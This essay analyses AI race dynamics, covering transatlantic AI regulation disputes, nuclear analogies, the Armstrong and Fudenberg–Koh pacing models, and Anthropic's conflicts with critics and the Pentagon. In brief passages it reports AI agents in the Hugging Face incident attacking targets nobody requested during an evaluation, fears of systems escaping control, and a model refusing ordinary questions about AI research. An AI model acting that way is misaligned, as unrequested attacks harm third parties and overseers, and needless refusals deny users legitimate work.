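In the dispute between the United States and the EU over hormone-treated beef, WTO judges ruled on the scientific evidence, but their ruling did not change how much risk European governments were willing to accept. The dispute ended because the EU could compensate American ranchers by letting them sell more hormone-free beef in Europe duty-free. It also helped that WTO rules capped retaliation, so neither side had to guess how far the other would go.

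### The quarrel over the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has drawn some of the same complaints. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and puts separate obligations on the developers of general-purpose models. It applies to any company in the world whose systems reach users in the EU. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), published by an American think tank, argues that the costs therefore fall mainly on American companies. It also argues that these costs could weaken the United States in its competition with China, whereas nobody in the beef dispute suggested that a quota might affect the balance of power.

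The American government has objected more strongly to other European laws. Its main targets are the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of large technology companies, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has hinted that lower American tariffs on European steel would depend on looser digital rules. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named the French AI developer Mistral among the firms that benefit from access to the American market. TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026* reports that the United States also restricted travel by Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner.

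Both sides have also made concessions. The European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to weaken and delay the AI rules, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, partly because Europeans want access to the best American models. In June the EU gave final approval to a trade deal that lowers tariffs on American goods. Around the same time, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

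Days later, officials from both sides met in Washington to discuss a possible regular dialogue on technology, including AI. *Բրյուսելը հակադարձում է Թրամփի տեխնոլոգիական սպառնալիքներին* (2026), on the Armenian site mitk.am, quotes European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who insisted that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory and promised a quick response to unilateral American measures. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports that by August the United States was accusing the EU of helping China evade tariffs, which the EU rejected.

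By late 2026, the dispute had escalated to legal and economic pressure, though the harshest threats were about taxes and platforms, not the AI Act. There is no sign that it will go further. The two sides are mostly allies, and Europe has a lot to lose from a breach. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* warns that promises meant to avoid American tariffs and export controls, including some to buy American chips, are already shaping European AI policy.

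Unlike the beef dispute, the quarrel was partly about American restrictions on exports of Anthropic's latest models, which were exceptionally good at hacking. The United States had only partly lifted the restrictions by the end of June, and European governments feared they could lose access to technology they depended on. Regnier objected that the EU was a trustworthy partner and not a security risk.

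### Unsafe reactors across the border

Nuclear power is a closer comparison with AI than beef is, because an accident in one country can do enormous harm in another. Austrians voted against nuclear power in 1978. In 2000, when the Czech Republic prepared to start a Soviet-designed reactor at Temelín, near the Austrian border, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings and their government threatened to delay Czech entry into the EU. That December, with the European Commission's help, the two governments agreed in Melk, Austria, on a safety review and an exchange of information. They agreed on safety improvements the following year. The plant opened, and the Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004. Austria still objects to the plant.

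Lithuania's dispute with Belarus was more hostile. A Russian state company built the Belarusian plant at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from Lithuania's capital, Vilnius. In 2016 workers let a reactor vessel slip during installation, and the company later replaced it. Lithuania complained under a treaty on cross-border environmental effects, whose members concluded in 2019 that Belarus had not properly justified its choice of site. Lithuania did not use force, but it passed a law declaring the plant a threat to its national security, gave iodine tablets to people living nearby and stopped buying Belarusian electricity when the reactor started up in 2020.

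Austria and Lithuania each wanted above all to stop a reactor, and both failed. Austria won some improvements because the Czech government needed Austrian consent to join the EU, but Lithuania had much less to offer or withhold.

### Attacks on suspected weapons programmes

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Iraq said the reactor was for research and allowed international inspections, but the Israeli government believed it would produce plutonium for bombs. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, so the attack may have delayed a plutonium bomb but encouraged Iraq to pursue a uranium one.

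In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined Israel's request that the United States attack it. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria to deny that the reactor existed and to avoid retaliating.

The attack on Iran in June 2025 was much larger. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors, and Israel began bombing the next day. The United States then struck three nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. Inspectors had confirmed that Iran was not complying, but their finding did not prevent the attack, which Israel had prepared well in advance.

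Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically which circumstances were associated with these decisions. They were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state seeking the bomb had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states' foreign policy interests differed sharply. The coefficient for earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team later reproduced the figure from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not show that earlier conflict was the cause.

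Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation kept states from attacking rivals' nuclear programs. A government that thinks a rival's bomb would threaten its survival will accept heavy losses to stop the rival from getting one. This is consistent with the bargaining model.

The sample of actual attacks is small. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts a little over a dozen occasions since 1941 on which anyone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons, and some of these happened during wars that had already begun for other reasons. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the 1960s and North Korea's in 1994 but attacked neither. The Syrian and Iranian cases came after the period the study covers, but they fit its findings well because Israel had fought several wars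 against Syria and had exchanged air and missile strikes with Iran in 2024.

### Why AI fits neither pattern

The reactor disputes differed from the attacks most clearly in what the objecting countries feared. Austria and Lithuania feared an accident that nobody wanted, while Israel feared that an enemy would acquire a weapon and use it. Fear of an accident leaves more room for compromise. Making an Iraqi bomb safer to handle would not have reassured Israel, but the Czech government could improve its reactor without making itself weaker, and it had its own reasons to avoid an accident, since Czechs would have suffered first.

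Other differences could also explain why Israel attacked and Austria and Lithuania did not, so it is hard to say how much each one matters. Austria and the Czech Republic had friendly relations, unlike Israel and the countries it attacked. Israel could also attack with little risk of an equal response, at least in 1981 and 2007, while Lithuania would have risked a war with Belarus and its ally Russia. Bombing a working reactor might have caused the contamination that its neighbours feared, a concern that also influenced Israel in 1981, when it struck Osirak before the reactor was operating.

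An advanced AI system can be both a safety hazard and a source of military power. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its products or an army break into an enemy's networks. Europeans regulate such models as products, while the American restrictions on Anthropic's models treated them more like weapons technology. A government that asks another to restrict a model because the model might escape control is also asking for a military concession, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

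Nuclear technology has the same problem in a milder form, as Osirak shows, but its civilian and military uses are physically easier to separate. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while bombs typically need about 90%. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67%, which let Iran keep a civilian programme while moving it further from a bomb. Nobody has identified a comparable limit for AI that would preserve the economic benefits for a country while removing the military ones.

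AI has one hopeful similarity to a faulty reactor, which is that a system that escaped control would probably harm its own developers too. But Lithuania could be fairly sure that Astravets would remain a power station, while a government that began by asking a rival to test its AI more carefully might later decide that the same system was part of a weapons programme. It would also have one less reason not to attack, because striking a data centre would not spread radiation across the border.

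## How rivalry between AI companies weakens or supports safety standards

Rivalry between AI companies is more likely to cause an accident than a violent conflict, because companies cannot bomb one another's data centres. Each company has a reason to cut precautions if that would put it ahead, but also a reason to keep them, because a disaster could ruin all the companies. Two mathematical models, one from 2013 and one from September 2026, help to show when the risk of disaster is enough to make companies keep their precautions.

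### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model appeared in a journal in 2016, and later researchers have built on it.

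In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working AI is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random value between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety. When µ is close to 0, the teams are about equally capable, so the race depends almost entirely on how much safety each team cuts, and all of them end up taking no precautions.

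Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. If n teams choose the same safety level, s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally safe rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

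If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its advantage over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. If e is 1 and the advantage is 0.2, the leader takes a fifth of the possible precautions. If it took more, the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

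These formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how capable each team is raises the danger because two teams that are nearly level can each see that a small cut in safety would be enough to win. They then undercut each other until few precautions remain. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability expects such a cut to change the result only rarely, so it has less reason to make one.

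An exception arises when capability matters little and enmity is low, because disaster is then more likely if each team knows only its own capability than if everyone's is public. With two teams and both the importance of capability (µ) and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% in the first case and 67% in the second. It is lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. More teams usually mean more danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce the danger by sharing discoveries or merging.

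How rivalry affects safety depends on who a disaster would harm. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster affects every team equally. In another race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), only the careless developer bears the risk. AI could cause both kinds of harm, but loss of control is the first kind, since an escaped system would not harm only its maker.

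### When two companies would slow down together

Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other afterwards, but real companies release new models several times a year and watch what their competitors do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this into account in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would choose *pacing* without a government forcing them to. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can keep up.

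In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters occur, called the *hazard*, can grow with the distance above the threshold. The risk can continue after a pause, because an AI model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up.

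Until a disaster happens, a firm earns exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and β is smaller than α. Its own progress therefore raises its profits more than equal progress by its rival lowers them.

Suppose the two firms start level on the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g, and their profits grow at g(α − β) without any risk. With a discount rate of r, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times their current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but a constant hazard λ adds to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times that profit. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). For a hazard that grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

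If g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff at (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here. If r is 0.2 and time is measured in years, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit. These numbers are all illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

At a hazard of 0.03, which is below the first cutoff, racing is worth 7.7. Each firm can get at least that much by racing, whatever its rival does, so no arrangement to pace forever would last.

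At 0.10, between the two cutoffs, racing is worth only 5, and both firms would prefer to pace. They may do so, because pacing is now an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. But racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does best to race too. The two firms could therefore end up in a race that neither wants. The loss from slowing down alone can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of a racing rival would earn 1.5% less if it waited for the rival to catch up before resuming than if it raced from the start.

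At 0.20, above the second cutoff, racing is worth 3.3, and both firms racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a small lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slowed down.

Slowing down becomes worthwhile at a lower level of danger when both firms do it, because each then benefits from the other's restraint. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth in its own profits, at a rate of (1 − g)α, while its rival's progress continues to reduce them.

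A moderately dangerous technology may cause more accidents than a very dangerous one. Firms that race at a hazard of 0.03 have a 26% chance of disaster within ten years, while firms that respond to a hazard of 0.20 by pacing along the threshold have none.

How early the firms start also matters. If they are level but already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain at risk in the meantime. In the example with a hazard of 0.10, they would wait up to about 2.3 years, but would rather race if it would take longer. Faster safety research helps, since raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.02 and 0.06. Firms that give more weight to future profits are at least as likely to pace as firms that give them less.

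*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, competitors lose so much by coming second that they deploy too early, no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms risk less by waiting because they can speed up again at any time and no single step permanently decides the contest.

### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

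In the analysis so far, each firm could see how capable its rival was. In practice, companies often have internal models that are stronger than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider what happens if a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, L.

A firm that had agreed to pace could then race in secret until its rival found out, building a lead of L(1 − g). The rival would then start racing too, but too late to erase the lead. In the example with a hazard of 0.10, pacing can survive a delay in detection of up to about four years. At 0.06, just above the first cutoff, it can survive only about eight months. If the hazard is below the first cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay, while above the second cutoff even a long delay does not rule it out.

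This version assumes that a model earns profits and creates risk only once its developer deploys it. The July 2026 incident suggests that a model can create risk before then, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation. Secrecy may therefore be more dangerous than this version implies, since a firm that raced in secret would also expose its rival to a risk the rival could not see.

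Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh recommend revealing internal progress, for example to outside evaluators. Both can be right, because a firm that knows its rival is close has a reason to take risks in a single contest, but in a long one, knowing each other's progress lets each firm notice when the other speeds up and respond.

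It is unclear whether AI companies are in a long contest or one that a single breakthrough could decide. Their frequent releases suggest a long one, but some people expect the first company to achieve *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors, to stay ahead permanently. In Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, explains this reasoning but doubts that such an "intelligence explosion" would be so dramatic. A company that expected to gain a permanent lead this way would have little reason to worry about how rivals might respond later.

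### The call to slow down

Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The following month, employees of several leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. By September, 1,386 people had signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, which is easier to agree on than an immediate slowdown.

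In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that two current Anthropic employees agreed with what he wrote.

Days later, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, though not halt it. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models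 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

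The plan fits Fudenberg and Koh's model fairly well. Evaluators would make secret racing harder, and coordination would help companies that prefer pacing but expect their rivals to race. However, an agreement among competitors to slow down might violate competition law. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason.

*Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that other company heads answered within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was necessary and promised to admit evaluators too. He did not think companies had to wait for an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and promoted his own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent audits but warned against leaving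 control to a handful of companies.

Altman's promise to give evaluators access is a good example of rivalry supporting a safety standard. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the most responsible. But giving access does not require a company to slow down, and companies would have to give up far more to accept limits on speed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

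The companies have slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and in September it was reportedly holding back its largest planned training run until new safeguards were ready. These pauses, like Anthropic's later delay of its next model, show that companies can slow down despite competition, but they are much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

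### Whether pacing would protect the leaders

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, asked why companies that were afraid of superintelligence did not simply agree not to build it. He wrote that demanding new regulation first would look like blackmail. Fudenberg and Koh's model provides a partial answer. When the hazard is between the model's two cutoffs, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. Sacks has a stronger case against companies that think the hazard is above the higher cutoff, because there a company in the lead would benefit from slowing down for a while whatever its rivals did.

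Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest companies of seeking to bend competition rules and called the result "a cartel by any other name". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but objects that Amodei wanted to set the pace of a race his own company was winning. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already suggested that AI companies emphasised security problems because they planned to sell the solutions.

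The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that experts thought the warnings could help them attract investors and shape the rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also distracted from present harms, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

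Whether pacing protects the leading companies depends on who slows down and by how much. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races whenever it is behind, so a leader that slows down loses its advantage. Amodei, by contrast, wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If every company had to slow down by the same amount, the leaders would stay in front, as Gomez and Karpf fear. A rule that applied only above a capability threshold would restrain the leaders first and let others catch up.

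Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms and does not let new ones enter, so it cannot show how pacing would affect smaller competitors such as Cohere. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest there may be a trade-off. Fewer teams and friendlier relations usually make a disaster less likely, but they can also make a market less competitive.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its own pledges. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, leaders of the campaign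 group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The accusation about pledges rests largely on Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that the original policy could have obliged the company to pause development even if its competitors continued. The new version dropped that commitment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, below the second cutoff, a company that expects its rivals to race loses by pausing alone, which may explain why such a promise is hard to keep. But dropping the promise also gives rivals another reason to expect a race.

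Anthropic's share prospectus supports the accusation that it is racing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company told investors each version of Claude can help build the next, and described this "virtuous cycle" as a possible competitive advantage. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, contrasted such claims with the company's public warnings about extinction.

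Whether Anthropic has lobbied for "self-serving regulation" is harder to settle. The Center for AI Safety accuses it of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Critics also objected to a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated, which would have overridden some state rules. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said in its defence that federal law should replace state rules only narrowly and in return for a stronger national standard, and he promised changes to the text. The blogger thezvi, who quotes Cimino in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the draft did not contain such a standard.

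Anthropic did not immediately answer the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), but in June it had responded to similar charges by arguing that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it allowed the least cautious developers to catch up. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays Amodei's October reply to another critic, in which he listed decisions that had lost the company money or influence, such as delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and supporting California's SB 53.

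The June argument rests on the assumption that it matters which company is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a given level of capability is equally dangerous whichever firm reaches it. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, its lead could reduce the risk. However, any company can claim to be more careful, and the signatories dispute that Anthropic is. On 25 November, Amodei conceded that self-improvement might need limits and that it would not be safe to let Claude carry it out alone. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) notes that he did not say where the limit should be.

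Despite the statement, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial share sale ever. This is a problem for the idea of a race to the top, which works only if investors, customers or employees punish companies that weaken their safeguards. Many investors may have disagreed with the accusations, or thought safety mattered less to their returns than growth.

### How far the companies' disputes have gone

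Much of the hostility between AI companies has been verbal. In August 2026, Sam Altman mocked an Anthropic advertising campaign that invited hard questions about AI, writing that he had thought it was satire. He also complained that Anthropic restricted access to its models (Financial Express, *Sam Altman mocks Anthropic's 'hard questions' campaign*). Public criticism of this kind is the first level of escalation.

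Some disputes have reached the second level, legal and economic pressure. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reports that some software companies began switching to cheaper models, partly because Anthropic had released products that competed with theirs. Researchers also complained that one of Anthropic's models refused to answer questions about AI research, and some critics suspected the company of exaggerating the dangers of open-weight models to win favourable rules. Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. AI companies also face lawsuits over loss of control. American developers have accused Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

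The Hugging Face incident could have become much more hostile if Hugging Face had believed OpenAI intended it. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded by calling for more openness about safety and asking to take part in Anthropic's evaluation programme. It probably helped that OpenAI had no apparent motive to attack Hugging Face and that a company with a grievance can go to court.

### What a worried company can do about a rival

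The two models are about accidents. In both, a firm can harm a rival only by getting ahead of it or by causing a disaster that ruins both firms, and the only penalty for breaking a pacing arrangement is a faster race. Nobody can sue, lobby a government or sabotage a data centre. The models help to explain how competition could lead to a disaster, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability of a conflict. They also do not cover violence by individuals against AI companies or their staff.

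They also leave out disagreements about the danger, because they assume both firms know the hazard. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one firm believed the hazard was 0.10 and the other 0.03. The firm that believed it was 0.03 would race. The other would expect this and race too, since 0.10 is below the second cutoff of 0.15. A sincere disagreement can therefore prevent pacing even when neither firm hides anything.

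The worried firm would value pacing at 6.7 years of profit but could expect only 5 from the race, so it would give up as much as 1.7 years of profit to make its rival slow down. A company can spend that money on lobbying, lawsuits or buying the rival. A state with the same fears about a foreign project could also consider sabotage. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, and they cite two proposals for sustaining restraint by threatening a rival's data centres.

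A company cannot make such a threat itself. If it cannot persuade or outbid a competitor, its most powerful option is to ask its government to impose a standard on both, but the government may want a different one.

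## Disputes between an AI company and its own government

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government wanted fewer restrictions on AI than the company did. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes, and the government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security.

### From a contract to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her August 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But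 they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks targets and attacks them without a human decision.

That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

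Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

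On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with the company. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

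Anthropic sued on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a second designation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk.

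### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth used two laws with similar definitions of a supply chain risk. Challenges under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
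| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

Lin held that the first law covers covert acts such as hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly over a contract. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas read the second law more broadly, taking "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

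Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only hostile and deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

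Her objection is strong, because if a bad motive is irrelevant, it is hard to see why Congress wrote "maliciously." National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the majority's reading could cover any software company that can cut off customers who do not pay, because such a company could "deny" the government access.

The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording of the two laws does not explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael complained in his memo of its hostility in the media. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. It noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy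 for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views.

The courts may have differed partly because they were reviewing different things. Lin was judging Trump's and Hegseth's angry public orders as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit was judging a procurement decision. But they also drew different conclusions from the same events. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and the D.C. Circuit thought this had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Lin pointed out that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

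### Who should have the final say

The dispute was mainly over whether a supplier had the authority to rule out some lawful uses of its technology in advance. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Hegseth did not dismiss Anthropic's worries about the technology.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a commander who depends on an AI system has to know it will work. Nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority feared that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Michael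 also testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

However, Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during a battle. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot see how the military uses it, change it or shut it down. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could do so, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. That worry has some basis, because tests could miss such tampering. But the Pentagon does test each new version before using it, and Lin observed that many other software suppliers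 could also hide something in an update.

Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger.

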